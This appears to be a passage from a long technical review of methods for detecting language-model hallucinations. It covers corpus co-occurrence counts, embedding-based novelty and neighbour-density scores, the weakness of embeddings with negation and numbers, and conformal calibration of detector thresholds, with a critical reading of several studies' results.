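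One test question was who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. The film's title was rare enough to trigger a search, after which the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director but gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. The two names never occurred together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Without retrieval, the model had named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. DRAGIN, a rival system that relies on the model's uncertainty, did not flag that name.

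Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The best alternative is the highest-scoring of the other methods, which include the model with no retrieval.

| Model | 2Wiki: best alternative | 2Wiki: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: best alternative | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
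|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

The system improved all five models, although only the first was trained on the corpus that supplied the counts. This supports using OLMo-2's corpus as a stand-in for undisclosed training data, at least for the subjects in these questions, which come largely from Wikipedia.

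The GPT models gain less when the score gives partial credit for overlapping words. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat's lead shrinks from 8.7 points with exact matching to 3.2, and GPT-4.1's from 4.6 to 1.0. Some of the improvement in exact matches may therefore come from giving answers in the expected form.

These figures also measure the whole system, so they don't show how accurately the counts detect errors. Both checks contributed. For the smallest OLMo-2 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, removing the first lowered the score by 2.5 points and removing the second lowered it by 5.1. More searching alone would not have produced the same result, because a rival method that searched after every sentence ran more searches than QuCo-RAG and scored far lower on HotpotQA. That method used the model's last sentence as its query, errors included, so part of QuCo-RAG's lead could come from its better queries.

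### When the names do occur together

A co-occurrence count is informative mainly when it is zero. If two well-known names never appear near each other in four trillion tokens, a claim that connects them probably has no basis in the corpus. A positive count shows only that some passage mentions both. "Charles Dickens" and "*Pride and Prejudice*" must appear together on many pages, since any list of English classics is likely to include both, so the false claim that Dickens wrote the book would pass this check.

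Min and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 200 wrong answers from each test set and had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by the co-occurrence check | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed because of a wrong relation | 60 (68% of missed) | 63 (59% of missed) |
| Flagged after adding a relation check | 149 (81%) | 156 (77%) |

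The check caught about half of the hallucinations. In most of those it missed, the two entities occurred together in the corpus but the model stated the wrong relation between them. The researchers then added a relation check for entities that co-occur. The system searches for the first entity, the relation and the second entity as one exact phrase, and treats a count of zero as a warning.

Detection rose to about 80%, but this kind of search again misses paraphrases. If the corpus says that a film was "made by" its director and the model writes "directed by", the phrase count is zero and the system flags a supported claim. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it shows the check's recall but not its specificity. Searches rose by 39% on HotpotQA and 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA, while exact matches improved by only 2.4 and 2.1 points, which suggests that many of the extra warnings were unnecessary.

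In QuCo-RAG, a false alarm only triggers one more search. Anyone who used the same check to label claims for readers would need to know how often false alarms happen, because each one would mark a correct claim as doubtful.

Positive counts are more useful for comparing a few possible answers than for approving a single claim. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used them to answer 719 multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis. GPT-4o extracted five symptoms or other clinical details from each question, and the program counted how often each one appeared near each of the five candidate diagnoses. Leaving aside a small constant that avoids zeros, the score for a diagnosis d with k details x₁ to xₖ is

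score(d) = C(d, x₁) × C(d, x₂) × … × C(d, xₖ) / C(d)ᵏ⁻¹

C(d, x) is the number of times the diagnosis and the detail occur together, and C(d) is the total number of times the diagnosis occurs. Dividing by C(d) keeps a common disease from scoring highest just because people write about it often. Suppose a rare disease occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, 100 times near the first of two symptoms and 50 times near the second. Its score is 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5. A common disease that occurs 100,000 times, with 500 and 400 joint occurrences, scores only 2, even though both of its joint counts are higher.

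With counts from Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo models, this method chose the right diagnosis 46.7% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 44.1%, and guessing would score 20%. The two methods gave the same answer to 38% of the questions, and 65% of those shared answers were correct. Corpus counts can therefore make a model's answer somewhat more credible when they favor the same answer.

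Still, the method was wrong more often than right. It also cannot use the absence of a symptom, because a page where fever is ruled out still contains the word "fever". Jia and colleagues dropped these details from the 16 questions that included them.

### When familiar associations cause the error

QuCo-RAG treats frequent entities and pairs as safe, but Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a frequent association can itself mislead a model. In their example, a prompt asks whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because his name and special relativity occur together so often in its training data.

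Their theory treats an answer as the result of a competition between two learned associations. Roughly, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least

(frequency of misleading association / frequency of correct association) × (confidence in wrong answer / confidence in right answer)

Each confidence measures how strongly an association favours its own answer. If the misleading association is 50 times as common and the two confidences are equal, the wrong answer is about 50 times as likely. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. This is a strong assumption, because the prompt contains the fact that should determine the answer. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption holds only in some situations.

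To test whether models make such errors despite knowing the facts, they wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The description in each question fit both scientists except for one decisive fact. They also asked about the facts separately. Four model families, each in two settings, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In 36% to 80% of those errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, error rates were at most 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

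This is good evidence that models can fail to use facts they have learned. The evidence that frequency is the cause is much weaker, because Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training data and did not measure frequencies in it. They tested a simpler explanation, that models tend to choose the more famous person. They measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Hu and colleagues suggest the cause is a strong link between a person and a particular award, employer or field, but nobody has yet counted those links in a training corpus and compared the counts with the errors.

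If these errors come from misleading associations in the corpus, co-occurrence counts will miss them, because the same associations produce high counts. Asking the model again doesn't help much either. SelfCheckGPT, which takes this approach, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on a small Llama model's answers to the scientist questions. A checker that compared each answer with the full profiles of both scientists reached 0.99, but it was given exactly the documents it needed.

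## Measuring distance to the nearest passage

Counting misses paraphrases, but an embedding model should place "Every state has to submit a plan" close to "states must file plans". Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore define the semantic novelty of an output y as its cosine distance from the most similar text in the corpus C:

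novelty(y) = min over all d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ is the embedding model. In the earlier example about quarterly reports, the output's novelty is 0.04, which is its distance from the nearest corpus sentence.

The formula takes a minimum, so a single similar passage is enough to give an output a low novelty score. Adding text to the corpus can lower this score but never raise it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same corpus. As with any embedding distance, a low score does not show that the corpus supports the output's claims.

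### Retrieving, reranking and calibrating

Davydov and colleagues used this idea to study SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose pretraining data is public. Embedding all that data took about 8,000 hours on an H100, a processor built for AI work. The text chunks and search index fill about 20 terabytes.

The program first looks for passages that resemble the output as a whole. It cuts the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50, and embeds them with a model called GIST. It then retrieves the 100 chunks whose embeddings are closest to the output's.

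One embedding summarises all 512 tokens of a chunk, so it loses detail. The program therefore rescores the 100 chunks with ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate embedding for every token. For each token in the output, ColBERTv2 finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up these similarities to get the chunk's score. Scoring the whole corpus this way would take too long, but it is manageable for 100 chunks.

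For the rescoring, the program cuts the output and the retrieved passages into pieces of 50 tokens, scores each piece of the output against the passage pieces, and keeps the highest score. It repeats this with pieces of 100, 150 and so on up to 500 tokens, because different lengths can give different results. If a model joins two paragraphs copied from unrelated documents, each paragraph has a close match in the corpus, but the combination may have none.

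Finally, the program scores human-written text that is not in the corpus and uses the median as a yardstick:

calibrated score = raw similarity / median raw similarity of human text of the same length

A calibrated score of 1 means the output is as similar to the corpus as typical new human writing is. A higher score means the output is less novel, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the distance defined above. The score comes from ColBERTv2, so it is not a cosine distance.

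Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 passages were enough by noting where ColBERTv2's top-ranked passage had placed in the first ranking. It was usually in the top 20 and rarely in the last ten, but they ran this check only on 500-token pieces. The best match for a 50-token piece may be in a document on a different topic, which a search based on the whole output would not retrieve. Scores for short pieces may therefore miss some copying, although this also affects the human text.

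### Why the raw scores mislead

The human text was new to the corpus, but its raw scores varied systematically with length and subject, partly because retrieval models respond to features of a passage that have little to do with its meaning.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested retrieval models on pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions per test. The models scored a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also gave higher scores when the answer came at the start of the document, when the document spelled a name exactly as the question did, and when it repeated the name.

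The researchers then combined several of these features. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeated the game's title and mentioned its mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher. The other named the publisher in a sentence with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. ColBERTv2 scored the document with the answer higher in only 7.6% of such pairs, and the best of the eight models did so in 8.0%.

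These biases can cause errors in either direction in a novelty test. A familiar claim can look new if its only match is a small part of a long passage, and a new claim about a well-known person can look familiar if a short passage repeats the person's name. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the biases using short questions, so the effect may be smaller when the program compares passages with passages.

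Davydov and colleagues measured the position effect in their first stage. They used a sentence from the middle of each of 9,518 web documents as a query, and moved the chunk boundaries so that the sentence fell in different places within its chunk. The right chunk usually ranked first wherever the sentence was. When the sentence came at the end, the chunk dropped about one place on average, which hardly matters when the program retrieves 100 chunks. But each query was an exact copy of a corpus sentence, and a paraphrase would be harder to find.

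The embeddings of long texts also bunch together, which makes different texts hard to tell apart. Earlier researchers blamed length, arguing that a model's attention mechanism smooths away more of the differences as a text grows. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that changes of subject within the text are the main cause.

Their argument starts from pooling, the step in which an embedding model combines many parts of a text into one list of numbers. Suppose the embedding of a passage is simply the average of the embeddings of its k sentences, each with length 1. If C is the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences, the average has length √(1 − (k − 1)C/k). The average cosine between the passage and its own sentences equals that length, so

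average distance from passage to its own sentences = 1 − √(1 − (k − 1)C/k)

This distance is 0.09 for ten sentences on one subject (C = 0.2) and 0.68 for ten unrelated sentences (C = 1). An output that copies one of the unrelated sentences word for word would therefore be, on average, 0.68 away from its source passage, and a minimum-distance test could classify it as new.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real embedding model, though such models do not simply average sentences. They joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, some consecutive and some random, and compared each joined text's embedding with the embeddings of its sentences. The more the sentences differed from each other, the further their embeddings lay from that of the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

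Distances also differ between embedding models. When Gao and colleagues embedded the sentences of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a collection of scientific papers, the average distance between two sentences was about 0.2 with one model, 0.6 with another and 0.8 with a third. The three models perform about equally well in practical tasks. With the first model, many unrelated sentences would count as close under the threshold of 0.20 that Kersting and colleagues used with SONAR.

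### A calibration with invented numbers

Suppose five 50-token pieces of human text have raw scores of 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.71, so the median is 0.50. Five pieces of a model's output score 0.45, 0.58, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.90. Dividing the model's scores by the human median gives 0.90, 1.16, 1.20, 1.32 and 1.80, with a median of 1.20. Suppose also that at 500 tokens the human and model medians are both 0.66.

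| | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Median raw score, human text | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Median raw score, model output | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Median calibrated score, model output | 1.20 | 1.00 |

In the raw scores, the model's output appears to become less novel as it gets longer. After calibration, the trend reverses. Only the short pieces were closer to the corpus than human text of the same length.

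Calibration removes only the average effect of length and subject. It divides the raw scores of all pieces of a given length by the same number, so a piece that scored highly because of a repeated name still scores highly. A calibrated score of 1.20 does not mean "20% less novel", because raw scores do not rise evenly with similarity.

The choice of human text also affects the results. For one set of test questions, Davydov and colleagues replaced the reference answers with other approved answers. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, still came out as more novel than base models, but the order of the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models reversed.

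### How novel the SmolLM models were

The team tested base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 Reddit texts and scientific papers from Dolma, which is not part of either model family's pretraining data.

Each model continued documents from their first 1,000 tokens and also wrote without a topic, starting from nothing or from a request such as "Generate a text". The continuations were more novel for every model. SmolLM's continuations scored about 1, like the human text, and SmolLM2's scored slightly higher. Davydov and colleagues explain that a model without a prompt produces text that is likely under its training data, while a prompt confines it to a narrower subject.

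For unprompted text, novelty mostly increased with the length of the pieces, but the scores still differed from those of human text at 500 tokens, where word-for-word matches are very rare. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had found. However, this is weaker evidence of reuse than an exact match would be, because two long passages about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if neither borrows from the other.

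The team also tested school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions that tempt people into common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and rewriting tasks (OpenRewriteEval). Nonsense scores as novel because it is far from everything in the corpus, so they kept only correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and only rewrites that overlapped enough with a reference text for OpenRewriteEval.

Correct mathematics answers were the least novel, mostly scoring close to 1, probably because there are few ways to write a correct solution. Answers to the TruthfulQA questions were the most novel. Part of this difference may arise because the team calibrated the mathematics and TruthfulQA answers against each set's own reference answers, but calibrated the rewrites against Dolma.

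On these tasks, the smaller SmolLM2 models were generally more novel than the larger ones. Davydov and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, in line with earlier studies. The evidence for this is mixed:

- The two sizes did not answer the same questions. The smaller base model got only 40 mathematics problems right and the larger one 394, so the comparison may be between easy problems and harder ones.
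- The instruction-tuned models showed no clear difference on the rewriting tasks, and the older SmolLM family showed no consistent pattern.
- In unprompted writing, the larger SmolLM2 base model was the more novel one at every length from 50 to 450 tokens.

Instruction tuning had a more consistent effect. Instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than base models on all three tasks. In the SmolLM family, this difference was clear only on TruthfulQA. On the rewriting task, the larger SmolLM base model produced more novel text than its instruction-tuned version for pieces of up to 250 tokens.

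When asked the TruthfulQA question "How many people are in your family?", the larger SmolLM2 base model replied that it had no comment, which scored 4.18. The instruction-tuned version apologised that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, which scored 0.52. Chatbots commonly give this second reply, but it looks new here because the index covers only pretraining data and the model learned to answer this way in later training. Some of the novelty that Davydov and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning may therefore be text from a source they did not index.

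### What a single score can tell

Davydov and colleagues intend their scores for comparing groups of outputs, and one of their examples shows that the score for a single output can be misleading. The larger base and instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models had to work out how long a car would take to cover 480 miles at half the speed of another car. Both halved 60 to get 30 miles an hour and divided 480 by 30 to get 16 hours, in almost the same words. The base model's answer scored 1.31 and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.73, which would make one solution less novel than human writing and the other more novel, although neither contains a new idea.

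The scores agreed better with human judgement when the answers differed more. A person read the two models' answers to 149 TruthfulQA questions that both had answered correctly and, without knowing which model wrote which, chose the more novel or creative answer to each. These choices matched the scores 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but it rests on one person and one pair of models. The choices and the scores may also both have depended on something simpler, such as the length of the answer.

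The results may not hold for the most capable models, which have far more than 1.7 billion parameters. Testing those models would require their training data. Where that data is available, building the index takes most of the computation. Once the index was built, scoring all the TruthfulQA answers took about 30 hours of CPU time and an hour and a half on a GPU.

### Crowded and sparse regions

Biomedical researchers use similar distances to find new work. SemNovel estimates a publication's novelty from its embedding distance to a reference corpus. In *A New Approach to Detecting Semantic Novelty of Biomedical Literature*, its developers present it as an alternative to counting new words or analysing citations. *A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories* (2026) extends the idea to patients' medical histories and warns that such estimates depend on the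 reference documents, the embedding model and the number of neighbours.

A fixed cutoff causes problems even within one subject. *Semantic Changepoint Detection for Finding Potentially Novel Research Publications* describes an earlier test that compared the titles of COVID papers with those of previous papers. The researchers set one distance below which titles were related and a larger one above which they were almost certainly unrelated. Between those distances, pairs of titles equally far apart were sometimes related and sometimes not.

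Distances are even harder to compare across subjects, because a corpus may have far more text on some subjects than on others. The federal regulations, for example, contain much more about comment deadlines than about geomagnetic storms. A distance of 0.12 from the nearest neighbours might be unusually large for a sentence about deadlines, while 0.30 might be normal for one about storms. Calibrating against human text would help, but it requires suitable text for every subject.

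Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, use the corpus itself as the yardstick. Their measure, relative neighbour density, compares an output's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. For any text with embedding v, they first calculate

ND(v) = average cosine distance from v to its Q nearest neighbours

They call this quantity "neighbour density", although a larger value means that the surroundings are emptier. They then find the output's P nearest neighbours, calculate ND for each, and count how many have a value no larger than the output's:

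score = 100 × (number of neighbours with ND ≤ ND of the output) / P

Wang and colleagues use P = 100 and Q = 50. The table shows the calculation with P = 5 and invented distances.

| Subject of the output | ND of the output | ND of its five neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment deadlines | 0.12 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10 | 100 |
| Geomagnetic storms | 0.30 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 | 40 |

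A fixed cutoff of 0.20 would mark only the storm sentence as novel. Relative neighbour density gives the deadline sentence the higher score, because that sentence is further from its neighbours than they are from their own. This method requires more searching, since the program also has to find the neighbours of every neighbour.

Wang and colleagues tested the method against a corpus of 25 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints. Their "novel" examples were 80 recent papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and 66 from the journal *Nature Medicine*. Their "non-novel" examples were 99 older, highly cited papers from each venue. The next table gives each method's AUROC, with novel papers as the positive class.

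| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to 100 nearest papers | 0.851 | 0.757 | 0.395 |
| Average distance to 5 nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown 10 similar papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

Within one field, plain distance did about as well as relative density. On the mixed set, plain distance fell below chance because the typical distance between a paper and its neighbours differs between the two fields. The language model, which dates from early 2025, also did poorly on the mixed set. Without retrieved papers, its judgements were close to chance even for NeurIPS.

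Plain distance falls to an AUROC of 0.362 on the mixed set, which is too low to come from simply pooling the two test sets. If the researchers had pooled them, half of all comparisons between a novel and a non-novel paper would have been within one field. The five-paper method gets nearly four-fifths of those right, so its AUROC would have been at least about 0.39 even if it got every comparison between fields wrong. If all the papers in one field had larger distances than all those in the other, the AUROC would have been between 0.62 and 0.67. The mixed set must therefore have had some other composition. Plain distance probably does lose accuracy when a test set mixes fields, but 0.362 is not a reliable measure of how much.

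Another difficulty is that the labels class *Attention Is All You Need* as non-novel. This 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was highly original, but thousands of similar papers have appeared since, so a score based on today's corpus measures how much similar work exists now. To find out whether the idea was new in 2017, a user would have to remove all later papers from the corpus.

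Wang and colleagues acknowledge that famous old papers may be too easy to tell from recent ones, and that borderline cases such as incremental or recently rejected papers would be harder. They also argue that scores can be compared across fields because they have the same distribution in each one. But if the distributions are the same, the method can't show that one field is producing more new ideas than another.

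Relative density also needs enough text on each subject. With only ten sentences about geomagnetic storms in the regulations, at least 40 of the 50 nearest neighbours of any storm sentence would be about something else. A smaller Q would keep the comparison on the subject, but Wang and colleagues found that too small a value makes the density estimate unreliable.

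## Why false sentences can lie close to true ones

A sentence can lie very close to the corpus and still get a crucial detail wrong. Kersting and colleagues show this with a 44-word sentence about university grants that begins with the claim that more funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" hardly affects the meaning, and the SONAR embeddings of the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Changing it to "may not be available" turns the announcement into a warning, yet the similarity is 0.98. A detector that relies on embedding distance would therefore rate the warning as closer to the original.

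Numbers cause similar trouble. SONAR can turn an embedding back into a sentence, so Kersting and colleagues took a sentence that gives a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million, added slight random noise to its embedding and decoded the result. They did this ten times. The central estimate of $29 million was correct every time, but the range was always wrong. Three sentences gave it as $77–$87 million and four as $7.7 to $8.7 million. The noise had moved the embedding by only about 0.03, a tenth of the distance within which they treat a corpus sentence as a neighbour. They don't show what SONAR produces without noise, so some of the errors may come from the encoding and decoding.

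They also decoded points between two sentences. One sentence called a restaurant's food terrible and its service slow, and the other called the food excellent and the service prompt. SONAR decoded the midpoint as a sentence that called the food excellent and the service slow. If the two original sentences accurately describe different restaurants, the decoded sentence is true of neither.

### Why a "not" changes so little

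Many embedding models learn from pairs of related texts. Training pulls the embeddings of each pair together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that this training groups texts by vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both the right sort of answer, so he predicts that their embeddings will be in the same area. He calls this a working hypothesis and has no proof that it holds for every model trained this way.

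Several tests show that embedding models have difficulty with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose models did not place a sentence much closer to a close paraphrase than to a simple negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), which made controlled edits to sentences, negation confused embedding models about three times as often as replacing a word with a more general one (29% against 9%).

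Part of the problem is that a negated sentence keeps nearly all of its words. Imagine a crude model that gives each word its own arrow, at right angles to all the others, and represents a sentence by the sum of its arrows. If a sentence has k different words and someone adds m new ones, then

cosine similarity = √(k / (k + m))

With k = 44, one new word gives a similarity of 0.99 and two new words give 0.98. This model does not represent meaning, but it also places the "not" sentence closer to the original than the "very well" sentence, because "not" is one word and "very well" is two. The grant example is therefore weak evidence that SONAR is insensitive to negation in particular.

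*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found the same flaw in other comparisons. People usually reverse a sentence by editing it, but they often restate one by writing it afresh. In the paper's test texts, the words shared with the original made up about 72% of all the words in either version for a reversal, and about 6% for a full rewrite. A direct comparison made the embedding seem insensitive to negation, because the reversal moved it less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When the comparison accounted for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases.

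Embedding models do register negation, but a change of wording can easily have a larger effect. In ordinary text, sentences that reverse a claim in the corpus still share most of their words with it, so they are the ones that pass a fixed threshold.

### Numbers and names

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the investor had a 20% stake in one answer and a 5% stake in the other. An embedding model passed if it placed the question closer to the 20% answer. On average, 13 models were correct 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

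Accuracy depended on how the number was written, averaging 62% for short decimals such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers. The best result was 74%, from the model NV-Embed-v2 on the short decimals. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for smaller, older designs. Deng and colleagues think models overlook details such as numbers mainly because training rewards them for capturing what a whole sentence or paragraph is about.

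This test is harder in one respect than checking an output against a corpus. To pass, a model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a corpus check only has to detect that an output gives 5% where the source gives 20%. The result shows that embeddings represent quantities poorly, but not how often a wrong number would go undetected at a given threshold.

One remedy is to check the numbers separately. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extracts the numbers from the output and the evidence, then divides how many they share by how many distinct numbers appear across both. If the evidence gives a range of 7.7 to 87 and the output gives 77 to 87, they share one of three distinct numbers, so the score is 0.33. The check would miss swapped numbers, because "rose from 5 to 8" and "rose from 8 to 5" contain the same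 ones.

Another remedy is to train the embedding model to separate texts that differ in their facts. *Focus On Facts* (2026) built about 83,000 sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that keeps the facts in a different style, and a version with altered facts. The alterations include swapped names, changed numbers, and causes exchanged with their effects. Training moves the original's embedding towards that of the faithful rewrite and away from that of the altered version, even if the altered version shares more words with the original.

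### Setting a threshold from known hallucinations

A user can't know from a threshold such as 0.20 alone how many errors will score below it and be missed. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of hallucinations are missed. It requires a set of known hallucinations and a score that is higher for more suspicious outputs, such as the distance from the nearest passage.

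Suppose we have nine known hallucinations and set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The detector flags anything that scores at least that much. A tenth hallucination from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of scoring lower than all the others and escaping. More generally, if there are n known hallucinations and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, then, leaving ties aside,

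chance of missing a new hallucination = k / (n + 1)

With n = 600 and a target of 5%, we need the largest k for which k/601 is at most 0.05. That is 30, since 30/601 is 4.99% and 31/601 is 5.16%. We sort the 600 scores from lowest to highest, use the 30th as the threshold, and flag every output that scores at or above it.

The guarantee holds for any score, but only if new hallucinations resemble the known ones. If a user calibrates on invented names and the model then starts getting dates wrong, the detector may miss far more than 5% of hallucinations. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so the detector could flag 80% of supported answers and still meet its target.

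### A test on four datasets

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used conformal calibration to find out how many false alarms a detector raises when it has to catch 95% of hallucinations. He averaged three scores, each of which compares an answer with the documents that a retrieval system supplied:

- The cosine distance between the answer and the closest document.
- One minus the probability that a document entails the answer's least supported sentence, as estimated by an entailment model. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second.
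- The share of important words in the answer that have no similar word in the documents.

He tested the combined score on four datasets. The false positive rate is the share of supported answers that the detector wrongly flags, which equals one minus specificity.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
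| HaluEval | False answers from ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six models in ordinary tasks | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

A detector that flagged 95% of all answers at random would also have a false positive rate of 95%, so the HaluEval result is no better than chance. The RAGTruth result is hardly better. The test set had only 65 supported answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 77% to 94.5%. The WikiBio result of 50% looks clearly better than chance, but it is based on at most 19 supported biographies, because 92% of the 238 contain hallucinations.

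The results differ so much because the scores of false and correct answers were far apart in Natural Questions but overlapped in HaluEval. In Natural Questions, swapped answers averaged about 0.49 and correct ones 0.11, with very little spread, so a threshold of 0.47 separated them completely. In HaluEval, false answers averaged 0.33 and correct ones 0.30, and individual scores varied widely. Catching 95% of the false answers required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every correct answer. Even with a target of 80%, the detector flagged 90% of correct answers, which is worse than flagging at random.

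Sinha also tried other methods on HaluEval. A larger embedding model from OpenAI flagged 100% of correct answers, a reranking model flagged 99%, and two entailment models combined flagged 57%. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge with access to the document, flagged only 7%.

The 7% and 100% figures are not directly comparable, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that if the embedding method also caught only 67%, it would still flag about 78% of correct answers, far more than the judge's 7%.

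Sinha's test doesn't show how well the judge could perform at a 95% catch rate. The judge outputs only "faithful" or "hallucination", so it has no threshold for a user to lower. To catch 95% of hallucinations, a user would have to randomly flag about 85% of the answers the judge had passed, which would raise the false positive rate to 86%. A judge that gave graded scores might do much better, but he didn't test one. His appendix gives the judge's false positive rate as 11% instead of 7%.

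### Artificial and natural errors

Sinha concludes that a detector can look perfect on artificial errors and fail on real ones. He counts only the swapped answers in Natural Questions as artificial, but HaluEval's errors are artificial too because, as Marín points out, researchers asked ChatGPT for false answers. The mistakes a model makes when asked for a convincing falsehood may differ from those it makes when asked for a correct answer. RAGTruth is therefore better evidence about natural errors, and its result supports Sinha's conclusion, though the test included only 65 supported answers.

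Marín's own results also conflict with Sinha's 100% on HaluEval. He used 10,000 of its question-and-answer examples and found that the cosine similarity between question and answer separated correct answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Sinha compared answers with the source document instead of the question, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Marín also measured

angle between answer and question / angle between answer and document

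A ratio above 1 means the answer is closer to the document than to the question. Correct answers averaged 1.18 and false ones 0.91. In a separate sample of 500 pairs, the false answer was further from the question than the correct one in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the embedding model. If a correct answer lies 60° from the question and a false one 70°, the average ratios put them about 51° and 77° from the document. Distance from the document should therefore have separated correct answers from false ones fairly well, and Sinha's result may depend on details of his setup.

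To collect errors that a model hadn't invented on request, Marín had a non-specialist answer 212 questions from memory on nine subjects, including medicine, finance and programming. He paired each false answer with a verified one of similar length and checked which was closer to the question. He also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for plausible false answers to the same questions. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer, across four embedding models. Guessing would give 50%.

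| Source of the false answers | Correct answer closer to the question |
|---|---|
| HaluEval (ChatGPT, on request) | 88–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on request | 73–76% |
| A person answering from memory | 69–78% |

Marín concludes that high scores on HaluEval mostly reflect traces of the instruction to write something false. His own results don't fit this explanation well, because Claude had a similar instruction and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. The difference more likely comes from some other feature of HaluEval, such as its questions or the form of its answers. But the table shows that a detector that performs well on one set of false answers may not perform well on another.

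Sinha also claims that embedding-based detection will get worse as models improve, because better models make subtler errors. He read 30 examples from each of two datasets. In WikiBio, 73% of GPT-3's hallucinations were invented facts, such as awards. In HaluEval, 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle distortions, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person. But ChatGPT had been asked to distort facts, so the difference may reflect the task rather than the model.

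In Sinha's averages, hallucinations score higher than supported answers on both HaluEval and WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio), although he writes that the scores run in opposite directions on the two datasets. The datasets differ mainly in the size of the gap between these averages.

RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison between models because they all did the same kinds of task. The false positive rates were 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral's and 86% for Meta's Llama 2, but the sample is too small for these differences to be meaningful. All the models in the four datasets date from 2023 or earlier, so Sinha's results can't show how easy current models' errors are to detect.

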